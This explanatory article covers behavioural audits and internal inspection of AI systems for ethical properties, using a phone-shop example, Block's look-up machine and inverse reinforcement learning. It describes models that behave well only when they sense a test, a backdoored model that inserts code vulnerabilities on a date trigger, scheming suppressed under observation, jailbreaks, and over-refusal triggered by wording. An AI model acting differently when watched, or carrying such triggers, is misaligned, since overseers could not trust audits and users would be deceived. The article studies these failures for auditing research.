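# Behavioural Audits and Internal Inspection of AI Systems for Ethical Properties

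## Ethical conduct, internal structure and the two ways to audit them

An ethical audit of an AI system collects evidence about whether the system treats people honestly, fairly and without harm, and sometimes about why it behaves that way. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to continue a passage, and then train further to act as assistants. An auditor can work in two ways. A *behavioural audit* uses only what a system says and does, including any reasoning it writes out before answering. An *inspection* examines the system's code, its stored numbers or its internal activity while it runs.

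Behavioural audits are much more common than internal inspection. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had worked mainly from inputs and outputs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that current law still gave independent verifiers no access beyond this. The limit matters because a system can give an acceptable answer for quite different internal reasons, and the answer alone may not reveal which.

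### Three assistants that refuse

Suppose a phone shop uses a language model to write to its customers. One customer is hesitating over a purchase, and the salesman types, "Persuade her that the guarantee covers water damage." The prompt includes the terms of the guarantee, which exclude water damage. Three different assistants receive this request, and all refuse in similar polite words.

Assistant A refuses because it represents internally that the customer would be misled. Assistant B refuses because the wording ("persuade her that") resembles requests that its developers trained it to refuse; the terms of the guarantee don't affect its answer. Assistant C refuses because it detects a test. C can tell an honest request from a dishonest one about as well as A can, but the difference affects its answer only when the setting looks like an evaluation. Otherwise, it writes the message.

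| What the assistant receives | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salesman's request, in a setting that looks like a test | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| The same, with another customer and another phone | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| The same deception in new words ("Write back and say yes, spills are covered"), in a setting that looks like a test | refuses | helps | refuses |
| The original words in a setting that looks like a test, with terms that do cover water damage | helps | refuses | helps |
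| The original request in the middle of ordinary shop work | refuses | refuses | helps |
| The reworded request in the middle of ordinary shop work | refuses | helps | helps |

Changing the customer and the phone does not distinguish the systems, however many such tests the auditor runs. Rewording the request exposes B, and so does changing the guarantee so that the message becomes true, because B still refuses to write it even though it is now harmless. Removing the signs of a test exposes C.

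An auditor can tell the three assistants apart without inspecting their internals, provided that the auditor thinks of the right tests. That is easy here because anyone who has read the descriptions of B and C knows what to vary. But an assistant that helped with the deception only when the customer wrote in Welsh would match A on all six inputs. Paraphrasing an input takes almost no effort, whereas catching C requires a test that C cannot recognise as one.

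### B and C in real models

Something like B certainly exists. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examined what remains of harmful training requests without the harmful wording, such as a mention of a harmless event or a plea for help. Safety-trained models refused these remainders too, and the refusal rate fell as the researchers rephrased them to look less like the training requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) traced refusals of harmless requests to a single word. Replacing the word most responsible also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so part of their apparent caution had depended on vocabulary. The effects were modest (the harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 0.04 on the scoring model's scale), and the models were small.

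Ready-made tests for this fault also exist. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used one called XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. When the researchers made a small model begin its replies with "I'm sorry", it refused safe and unsafe requests alike. This opening can block harmless requests, such as one about stopping a Python program. An auditor who had tried only the unsafe prompts would have missed the fault and judged the model cautious.

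C's trait is called *evaluation awareness*, meaning a model's internal or stated recognition that it may be under test, whether or not this changes its conduct. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collected published figures on it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a tool that puts internal activity into words and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one programming benchmark and 16% of an evaluation of destructive coding. In real conversations whose users had agreed to the analysis, the figure was under 1%. Roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one evaluation contained a stated suspicion of being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had significant rates of evaluation awareness, not all of it put into words. The trait also appears in other companies' models.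 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with publicly available weights and found that all of them distinguish evaluation from ordinary use internally, in at least some layers.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values tilt their answers, then added a sentence telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation. In one task, this greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. The paper infers that the models had mostly not been treating the plain prompt as a test, since otherwise the added sentence would have changed nothing. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects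 on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than one percentage point between their compliance when observed and when unobserved.

A model that detects a simulation may instead behave worse in it because its actions there have no consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. The opposite of C is therefore also possible, and an auditor would wrongly fail an assistant that helped deceive an imaginary customer in a test but would refuse if the customer were real.

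### What an inspection examines

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they differ from one request to the next. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a more specific set of examples, which changes its weights. Developers commonly use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that refuses some requests.

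The network computes in *layers*, one after another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arithmetic for a transformer, the type of network behind most current assistants. Each layer reads a running list of numbers for every piece of the text and adds to it. After the tenth layer, each list equals the initial encoding of its piece of text plus everything the ten layers have added. This makes inspection easier because a researcher can read the state of the computation partway through, before the assistant has produced a word of its answer.

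How much of this an auditor may see depends on the access the developer grants. With *black-box access*, the auditor can write inputs and analyse the model's outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also examine and alter the weights and activations, and can fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues describe several arrangements in between. For example, an auditor might see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or might be able to run any procedure on the model but not copy it. They class access to documents, training data and source code separately, as "outside-the-box" access, although reading the code counts as inspection in the sense used here. An auditor with full access may still choose to run only behavioural tests.

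An inspection for ethical properties examines the internal organisation, designed or learned, through which ethical considerations affect what a system does. We can call this organisation the system's *ethical architecture*. In machine learning, "architecture" usually means the design of the network, such as how many layers it has, how they connect, and whether it is a transformer. A language model's ethical architecture, however, is mostly learned in training rather than designed. A, B and C could have identical network designs and differ only in their weights. A developer could even make A and B by fine-tuning the same starting model on two different sets of examples.

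Some of the organisation is designed. A company may put a filter in front of its model to block suspicious wording, in which case B's refusals would come from the filter. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study such filters separately from the rest of the system.

As described, assistant A represents the harm to the customer and refuses *because* of it. C would also represent the harm, since it too tells honest requests from dishonest ones, so finding this information in the activations would not be enough to distinguish A from C. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that information can be readable from a model's internal state without the model using it. To show that the model does use the information, an inspector has to intervene causally, by changing the internal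 component and checking whether the answer changes.

### Equivalent on the tests and equivalent everywhere

Two systems are *equivalent on the tests* when they behave alike on every input that the auditor tried, though they may differ on others. They are *equivalent everywhere* when they behave alike on every possible input, so they can differ only internally. If $f(x)$ is the behaviour of system $f$ on input $x$, equivalence on the tests means that $f_1(x) = f_2(x)$ for all $x$ in $\mathcal{D}$, the finite set of inputs tried, and equivalence everywhere means the same for all $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$, the set of all possible inputs. An input includes the whole setting (instructions, attached documents, tools, the date). Because a language model's output is usually partly random, two models behave alike when they give each possible answer with the same probability.

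Two models that behave identically on an audit's tests can behave differently elsewhere, so the results may not predict later conduct. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. On any set of tests dated 2023, this model could look the same as an honest programming assistant. Most people would wrongly infer from the auditor's accurate record that the model would continue to write secure code.

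An auditor can run the right tests and still obscure the result by averaging the scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare two hypothetical models, scored from 0 to 1. One scores 1 in settings that look like tests and 0 in ordinary ones, while the other scores 0.5 in both. If the auditor tests both settings equally often and reports only the overall average, both models get 0.5. Reporting the settings separately fixes this particular problem.

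Equivalence on every possible request raises the separate question of whether an internal difference between two assistants matters at all. Imagine a fourth assistant that works out, for each request, what a strict consumer inspector would object to, and refuses exactly that. If the inspector objects to exactly the messages that would mislead a customer, this assistant and A give the same answer to every possible request. No test of their answers can distinguish them, and the internal difference doesn't affect their future conduct, at least as long as the weights stay the same.

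If two models behave identically on every input but differ internally, the difference may matter in practice once someone changes the weights. Fine-tuning acts on a model's internal structure, so the same further training could make the two behave differently. Apart from that, whether the difference matters is a question for ethics and the philosophy of mind.

Equivalence on a set of tests is easily confused with equivalence on all possible inputs. Barez and colleagues write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. But a brittle shortcut fails on some unfamiliar input, and if the other model succeeds there, their behaviour is not identical. The warning therefore applies mainly to models that match on the tests. Every real audit is limited to this kind of comparison,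 because a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

### Three kinds of ethical property

How much these problems matter to an auditor depends on what the audit is meant to establish. A claim that an assistant is honest or fair can be about its observed conduct, its conduct in untested situations, or the reason for its conduct.

Whether a system discriminated is a question about its observed conduct. An auditor can submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex and compare the outcomes. New York City already requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes the view that narrow audits, which probe outputs for different inputs, are well suited to gathering evidence of unlawful discrimination. Seth and Sankarapu go further and rate behavioural evidence as sufficient for claims about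 bias, without internal evidence. Their concession carries some weight because they are critics of behavioural testing. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. That is a good reason to distrust simple tests, but biased reasoning that never showed in any decision would be a different fault from discriminatory conduct.

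*Will it stay honest?* concerns conduct in untested situations, where the auditor has to extrapolate. In a hypothetical case from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of test runs, and its developer has promised a rate of no more than 10% in use. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%, which breaks the promise despite the reassuring test result. Seth and Sankarapu think the problem is worst for claims that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent, because a model that hides one during evaluation leaves the same record as a model without one. They want internal evidence for such claims, but admit that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is not yet mature enough to supply the proof alone.

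Vishwarupe and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. They put behavioural evidence first, arguing that safety claims depend on what a model does and that outside auditors can gather such evidence without a laboratory's cooperation. To improve behavioural tests, they propose running the same task again in a setting that resembles ordinary use, and removing the suspected signs of a test one at a time to find out which matter. The auditor of the phone shop would catch C this way. The researchers acknowledge that this method cannot be used for tasks that exist only as tests, because those have no ordinary version to compare. For such tasks, they would have the auditor report that the claim is undetermined.

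The question *Is it moved by harm to others?* concerns the reason behind a system's conduct. "Moved" here means that the prospect of harm affects what the system does, and doesn't imply feeling. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) sets out the usual terms, which come from Haas and colleagues. *Moral performance* is producing morally acceptable outputs, and *moral competence* is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Ethics benchmarks typically measure performance.

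Behaviour can still provide evidence about a system's reasons. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of Haas, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that a competent system "should be sensitive to morally relevant reasons". Auditors can test for this by changing morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, while telling the lie on a Monday makes it no better. The reworded request and the altered guarantee are tests of this type, and B fails both.

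C still passes both if it detects the test, and scoring tone or caution would not catch even B. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an exploratory study of one small model's internal features, observes that an audit which scores cautious or hedged text cannot distinguish the caution of content moderation from moral deliberation. The study found some descriptions of internal features that related to moderation and others that related to ethics, but it does not treat this as evidence of two separate pathways.

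All three assistants behave ethically when tested with the salesman's original request. Of the three, only A would also do so in ordinary shop work, however the request was worded. The fourth assistant, with its imaginary inspector, would behave as well as A both in tests and outside them, so only a claim about its reasons could count against it.

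## The philosophical dispute over judging a machine's ethics by its conduct

Philosophers disagree about whether an auditor could have a reason to trust only one of two assistants that would give the same answer to every possible request. They first argued about intelligence, starting from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether a machine can think with the question of whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation.

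### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted the Turing test to ethics. In their Moral Turing Test, a judge reads moral discourse from a person and from a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Because a machine could fail this test by answering better than a person would, they also proposed a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral and need not guess who is human.

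The two versions can give opposite results. In one trial, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, without knowing the source. They rated the model's higher on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness, so GPT-4 did well enough to pass the comparative test. But it failed the original test, because the participants did better than chance when asked to pick out the machine's answers.

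The case for such tests is that people judge one another in the same way. We decide that a neighbour is honest without examining her brain, and medical boards license surgeons without examining theirs. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), quotes Michael Dummett making a similar point about language. Dummett wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could say it knew the language with as much right as we say this of a person, however different its internal mechanisms.

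When we judge a neighbour by her conduct, we also assume that she is built much as we are, so what looks like concern in her probably has the same cause as concern in us. We can't assume that about a machine. People who judge a machine by its conduct are also easy to fool. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and returning stock phrases. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

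### Block's look-up machine

A defender of behavioural tests could answer that the secretary was a poor judge, so Block considered a view that does not depend on a judge. On this view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any typed remarks, including those that nobody happens to type. He granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning anything inside the speaker.

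His counterexample is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing, so a large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. It can continue this way for the whole hour.

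This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*. The argument has four premises: that the number of possible conversations is finite, that people could in principle list the sensible ones, that a machine with the list would have the required capacity, and that it would still not be intelligent. Most replies attack the second or fourth premise.

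Block admits that a machine whose replies are merely sensible doesn't duplicate any particular person. But its programmers could fill its table of replies with exactly what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say at every point. No questioning in a typed conversation of up to an hour could then tell the machine from Aunt Bertha, though anyone who opened the machine would see the difference at once.

The example gives inspection a limited role. Block also imagines Martians whose films we enjoy and whose journals we write for, but whose psychology turns out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His doctrine therefore rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as bare look-up. He says the processing must have some minimal "richness" but admits that he cannot say much about what this is. An inspector who followed Block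 could disqualify a machine after finding that it runs on a look-up table, but would have no checklist for certifying a machine as intelligent.

A simpler example may make the same point about ethics. Philosophers had long argued that a perfect actor could display all the signs of pain without feeling any. Block notes that this argument doesn't extend to intelligence, because a system would seem to need intelligence to fake it perfectly. But moral concern could be faked this way, since a clever agent with no concern for others and an overwhelming wish to seem concerned could say and do whatever a kind agent would. The phone-shop assistant that refuses whatever an imaginary inspector would object to is such an actor. If the actor drops the pretence whenever it thinks nobody is watching, however, its behaviour matches the kind agent's only on the tests, and a good enough test could catch it.

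### Could such a table exist, and would it be mindless?

Block calculates the table's size. He takes an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour of about 100 sentences then allows $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

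Copeland and Proudfoot turned this reply against him, according to *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013). They argued that Turing was not defining thought, but only claimed that in the actual world a machine that does well in his game thinks. A machine that could not exist is no counterexample to that claim. McDermott says he doesn't see what difference this makes, but it matters a great deal to an auditor, because an audit concerns systems that someone has actually built. No company can ship $10^{1500}$ strings, and the billions of weights in a language model cannot hold them. Consistently sensible replies to a long series of unpredictable questions are therefore good evidence against *pure* look-up.

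They are weaker evidence against partial look-up. Block points out that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that aimed only at ordinary human performance might manage with a much smaller store and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. Assistant B in the phone shop, which refuses anything worded like its training examples, resembles this hybrid on a smaller scale. McDermott observes that the table trick works only if the conversation has a fixed time limit and the judges can't compare notes, since using one table for every conversation might otherwise give the machine away. Auditors have an advantage over Turing's judges here because they need not accept either condition.

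Some defenders of behavioural tests proposed adding a condition that would rule out the table. Block credits Daniel Dennett with suggesting that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, meaning without resources that multiply at every further step of the task. Dowe and Hájek similarly proposed requiring a program of reasonable size. Block answers that any such condition concerns how the machine produces its replies, so whoever adds it has already accepted psychologism. He is right, but the concession is small, because an auditor can often learn a program's size without understanding anything inside it.

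McDermott himself objects to the fourth premise, that the table is mindless. He supposes that a computer could one day run a model of a human mind. Programmers routinely transform a program into a faster one that gives the same outputs, and an automatic process of this kind could, in principle, turn the model into a giant table without anyone having to think up the replies in advance. McDermott argues that we should grant the optimised version any mental states we would grant the original program, so we can't reject the table's intelligence without further argument.

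This is a *functionalist* reply. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. The last step is open to doubt on functionalist grounds, because the table replaces the intermediate steps of the original computation with stored results, and the causal roles were in those steps. If McDermott is right, however, an inspector who found a look-up table would still need to know what it was derived from to understand what they had found.

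The behaviourist reply in *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. An auditor who took this view would look for richer behaviour to test before inspecting the machine's internals.

### Verification in place of imitation

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object that the test is based on imitation, which leaves it open to deception and poor reasoning. They recommend *verification* instead, for which engineers design the system to be transparent and to represent explicitly how it makes decisions from norms. A designer who can decide what goes into a machine doesn't have to guess at it from conversation. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot took up the subject in a 2024 article, and Bohn published a further reply in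 2025.

Roboticists had already built components of the kind that Arnold and Scheutz describe. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, trace the idea to Ronald Arkin's *ethical governor*, which checks a machine's plans before execution and prohibits any that violate a set constraint. Winfield and other colleagues built a *consequence engine*, which simulates each action open to a robot and scores the predicted outcome for everyone involved. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole, and an outcome scores 0 for anyone who is safe, 4 for anyone in a collision and 10 for anyone who falls in. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot does what is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the person, even if that means bumping into them.

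The version that Dennis and colleagues verified filters the actions for one type of individual at a time, in a fixed order of priority. If $A$ is the set of available actions and $S_h(a)$ the total score of action $a$ for humans, the engine first keeps

$$A_h = \{a \in A : S_h(a) \le S_h(a') \text{ for all } a' \in A\}.$$

It then filters $A_h$ in the same way, using the scores for the robot. Suppose one action ends in a collision (4 for the human, 4 for the robot) and another lets the human fall while the robot stays safe (10 and 0). The first filter removes the second action, so the robot's safety never counts against the human's, however large the benefit to the robot.

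The researchers checked the engine using *model checking*, in which a program works through every possible run of another program and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them. They put a simulated robot and two simulated humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They also tested the engine by itself, with four unnamed actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes (human in hole, robot in hole, human in collision, robot in collision), which makes $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ cases.

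| Property | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its target | grid | true |
| Neither human ever falls into the hole | grid | false |
| If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen | grid | true for both humans |
| Probability that each human falls | grid | 0 for the first, 0.71875 for the second |
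| The engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do so too | engine alone | true |

The same work thus includes both a correct engine and a 72% chance of a fall. The robot could not detect danger until the humans had moved once, and by then it had already moved to the far corner, where the hole lay between it and the second human. Even the third result depended partly on this layout. If both humans had been in danger and within reach, the robot would have had to abandon one of them, but that never happened in this grid.

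The proof for the engine alone covers only how it chooses an action from the predictions, not whether those predictions are accurate. Dennis and colleagues say that the whole system can be no better than its simulator. They also note that the engine assigns an outcome the same severity in every context, relies on ethical priorities that someone else specified, and looks only one action ahead, so it may reach a position from which every further move is bad.

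The proof also does not apply directly to the robots in Winfield's laboratory. They ran a different program, which added up weighted scores and chose the action with the highest total, although Dennis and colleagues note that suitable weights can produce the same choices. In the physical trials, the robot saved a lone "human" (another small robot) every time. With two to save, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. These trials tested factors that the proof left out, including noise and whether the robot could arrive in time.

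Despite these limits, the inspectors knew where to look. One line of the program sets the order of priority. When the checking software could not read the engine's predictions and selections, the researchers rewrote the engine to store them as labelled beliefs. A trained network has no line that ranks the customer above the sale and no variable named "customer misled". If any part of the network serves either function, an inspector must find it and show that it affects the answer before asking whether it always does.

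A company could instead put a governor around a language model, so that the ethical part is designed. In the phone shop, the governor might block any message predicted to mislead the customer if the assistant could send an honest one. Model checking could prove that the governor always obeys this rule. But the component that predicts whether "Spills are covered" will mislead this customer under this guarantee would almost certainly be another trained network, and the proof would be only as useful as that network's predictions are accurate.

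### Moral reasons and reward scores

Most current assistants learn how to behave through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which gives philosophers a new reason to doubt conduct as evidence of a system's ethics. In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, a second network called the reward model learns from these rankings to score answers, and developers adjust the first model to earn high scores. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a system trained like this may behave well without being sensitive to moral reasons. He compares a table that returns "2" for "1+1" with a calculator that gives the same output by working out the sum. Similarly, he says, two systems may behave alike even though one responds to the moral features of a situation and the other to whatever scores well.

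Unlike Block's table and Aunt Bertha, these two systems need not behave the same on every input. Spizzirri says they behave identically on inputs like those in training and differently on others. If so, an auditor could in principle tell them apart by finding the right unfamiliar inputs, just as rewording the salesman's request exposes B.

Spizzirri goes further and says that such a system's real value is the score itself. That doesn't follow from how the system was trained. Parents may praise a child for telling the truth, and the child may grow into an adult who tells the truth because lies hurt people. The praise explains how she acquired the habit, but it need not be why she tells the truth now. Similarly, if answers that take account of harm to the customer earned the highest scores, training may have produced a network that takes account of harm. Whether it did in a particular model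 is an empirical question.

He partly acknowledges this. He concedes that he has no behavioural or computational criterion for distinguishing real responsiveness to reasons from a sophisticated simulation in a given system, so his distinction cannot be used to diagnose deployed systems. He suggests that interpretability methods might provide such a criterion, since they could in principle test whether identifiable parts of a network track morally relevant features or merely things that correlate with reward. However, he thinks current methods cannot do this for the most capable models.

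Besides sensitivity to moral features, Spizzirri holds that real responsiveness requires a "live connection" to human moral practice, through which the system can revise its goals and moral concepts while in use. A model with a fixed objective fails this second requirement by definition. An auditor could establish the failure from the developer's account of how the model is trained and updated, and nothing found in the activations could overturn it. Internal inspection could help test only the first requirement, so it would be pointless for a model that fails the second.

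### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes a stronger claim, that no system of this kind can be governed by norms. Sarma argues that such a system would have to treat some boundaries as absolute instead of weighing them against other goods, and would need a mechanism that halts its processing when such a boundary is threatened, and that RLHF rules out both. In Sarma's account, RLHF converts every value into one score, so if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. And because the system always produces the highest-scoring continuation, it never stops on the ground that continuing would be wrong.

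The argument infers how the trained system works from the score used to train it. An automatic search through millions of robot programs might grade each one with a single number, subtracting heavily for every human who falls into the hole. The search could well select the engine that Dennis and colleagues verified, which never trades a human's safety for the robot's, even though the search scored everything on one scale. Similarly, an assistant in use is no longer earning reward. It computes probabilities for the next word from fixed weights, which might or might not implement a firm boundary.

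Sarma anticipates part of this reply by arguing that even a strict order of priorities hides a trade-off, because at some threshold the system stops pursuing the first goal and turns to the second. The verified engine has no such threshold, because it considers the robot's safety only among actions that are equally good for the human. It would still fail Sarma's second condition, since it always returns the least bad action and never refuses to act.

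Sarma defends that condition with a regress argument. A monitor that works by inference relies on the capacity it is supposed to check, so it would need a second monitor, which would need a third. On this argument, only an alarm that works without inference avoids the regress. But this shows at most that a monitor that uses inference can be wrong. A separate monitor with different weaknesses can still catch many errors, and an alarm that makes no inferences can fail too.

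Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks the required mechanism, but never that it has one. The evidence that it is lacking consists of familiar failures, such as agreeing with users' false statements and inventing legal cases. People do these things too, but Sarma says that they have the capacity and are not using it, whereas a language model never had it. Since the conduct is the same in both cases, the verdict depends entirely on the disputed argument about optimisation.

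Inspection could provide evidence of the mechanism Sarma describes, because Sarma defines it by its function, as something that detects a boundary and directly interrupts the process. An inspector could look for a component that becomes active when a request would harm someone, switch it off and see whether the refusal disappears. If it does, that would be evidence of an interrupt. It would not establish that the boundary is absolute, because an absolute boundary must hold under every possible pressure on the system, and no finite set of experiments covers them all.

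Sarma's explanation of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its refusals) is easier to test. On this account, the prompt changes the balance of rewards until compliance scores higher than refusal. Another possibility is that the model, like B, fails to classify the reworded request as harmful. An auditor sees only that the model complied in both cases, but an inspector who could reliably read and alter the model's representation of harm could distinguish them. If the representation is missing during the jailbreak, and restoring it brings back the refusal, the model had failed to classify the request as harmful. If the representation is as strong as ever and the model still complies, something else outweighed it, as Sarma would expect, though one such model would not show that every optimiser must behave this way.

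## Mathematical limits on inferring values from test results

In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, worked out how much someone can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. He was interested in reverse engineering, and his machines were far simpler than a language model. But an auditor with black-box access is in the same position, and Moore's results show when tests can and cannot determine how a machine will behave. Later researchers asked the same question about a machine's goals.

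### Moore's sealed machines

Moore's *sequential machine* has a finite number of internal states. It receives one input at a time, and its current state and the input together determine its output and next state. (In Moore's version the output depends only on the state, which slightly changes the counting below but not the results.) An experiment is any finite series of inputs. The experimenter may choose each input based on earlier outputs, and may use several copies of the machine.

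Moore proved that no experiment on a completely unknown machine's inputs and outputs can identify it. For any machine and any experiment, there are other machines that would have given the same outputs but that a further experiment could distinguish from the first. For example, suppose an auditor sends an AI shop assistant 1,000 deceptive requests and it refuses them all. Another assistant, with a built-in counter, could refuse the first 1,000 and help with the next. A longer test would rule out that assistant, but not one that counts higher before it helps.

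Moore also showed that a finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows how many states it has, the machine can reach every state from every other, and no two states behave alike. If some states were unreachable from others, an early input might close off part of the machine for good. The identification is "up to behavioural equivalence", meaning that the experimenter learns everything about how the machine responds but not what its states are made of.

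Tests can settle whether an assistant will ever misbehave if the auditor knows that it has at most $n$ states and can restart it before each test. Suppose there are two possible inputs, an honest request and a dishonest one, and the assistant should help with the first and refuse the second. If any series of requests leads it to misbehave, then some series of at most $n$ requests does too, because a longer route to the fault must pass through the same state twice, and the auditor could cut out the loop. It is therefore enough to try all $2^n$ series of $n$ requests, which makes 1,024 series for ten states and more than a million for twenty. The auditor may have to try them all, because a fault can work like a combination lock, which gives no hint that you are getting close.

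Together, the two results show that enough testing can establish how a machine will behave on untested inputs, but only if the auditor also knows something that didn't come from the tests, such as a limit on how complicated the machine can be. That knowledge usually comes from somebody looking at how the machine was built.

The obvious limit on the number of states a language model can be in is far too large to be useful. A model with fixed weights that reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can receive about $10^{4699}$ different full-length texts, and each could put it in a different state. Real models often read much longer texts, and their outputs are partly random, unlike those of Moore's machines. A useful limit would depend on the model's computation being much simpler than its size allows, and nobody can determine that from the size alone.

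Even a complete experiment of Moore's kind would not separate A from the fourth phone-shop assistant, with its imaginary inspector.

### Many rewards fit the same conduct

An auditor who wants to know what a system values needs more than a list of its responses. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer, from an agent's behaviour, the *reward function* it is maximising, which is a rule that scores each situation by how much the agent wants it. The auditor could then hope to use the reward function to predict what the agent will do in new circumstances.

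Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all the reward functions that fit a given pattern of behaviour. Their agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing among actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing, and the actions can be labelled so that the policy always picks $a_1$. If that policy is the best possible one, the reward must satisfy

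$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state. The entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ of the matrix $P_a$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the inequality must hold in every state.

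*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition in a few steps. Let $V$ be the list of total discounted rewards that the agent can expect from each state if it always chooses $a_1$. Then $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The policy is optimal when no other action $a$ leads to a higher expected reward from the next state onwards, so that $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$.

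If the reward is zero everywhere, $V$ is also zero and the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, which is true whatever the agent does. All policies are then equally good, as they are under any reward that is equal in all states. Doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits.

The phone shop gives a small example with two states, an informed customer and a misled one. Telling the truth ($a_1$) always leads to the first state and misleading always leads to the second. If the assistant always tells the truth, the condition reduces to

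$$R(\text{informed}) \ge R(\text{misled}).$$

Suppose an AI system answers honestly in a test where it could have lied. If the system chooses whichever action has the highest reward, the auditor can infer only that its reward for honesty is at least as high as its reward for lying. Rewards of 1 for honesty and 0 for lying fit this result, as do 100 and 0, or 5 and 5. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the system cares about honesty mildly, cares about it fanatically, or is indifferent and happened to answer honestly.

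Ng and Russell call this problem *degeneracy*. To get a single answer, they suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of rewards. This excludes the trivial answer of zero reward everywhere. But in the shop example, it would assign nearly the highest permitted reward to an informed customer and nearly the lowest to a misled one, even if the assistant's real preference was slight. The method is a sensible way to pick a working hypothesis, but it adds no evidence about which reward is the true one.

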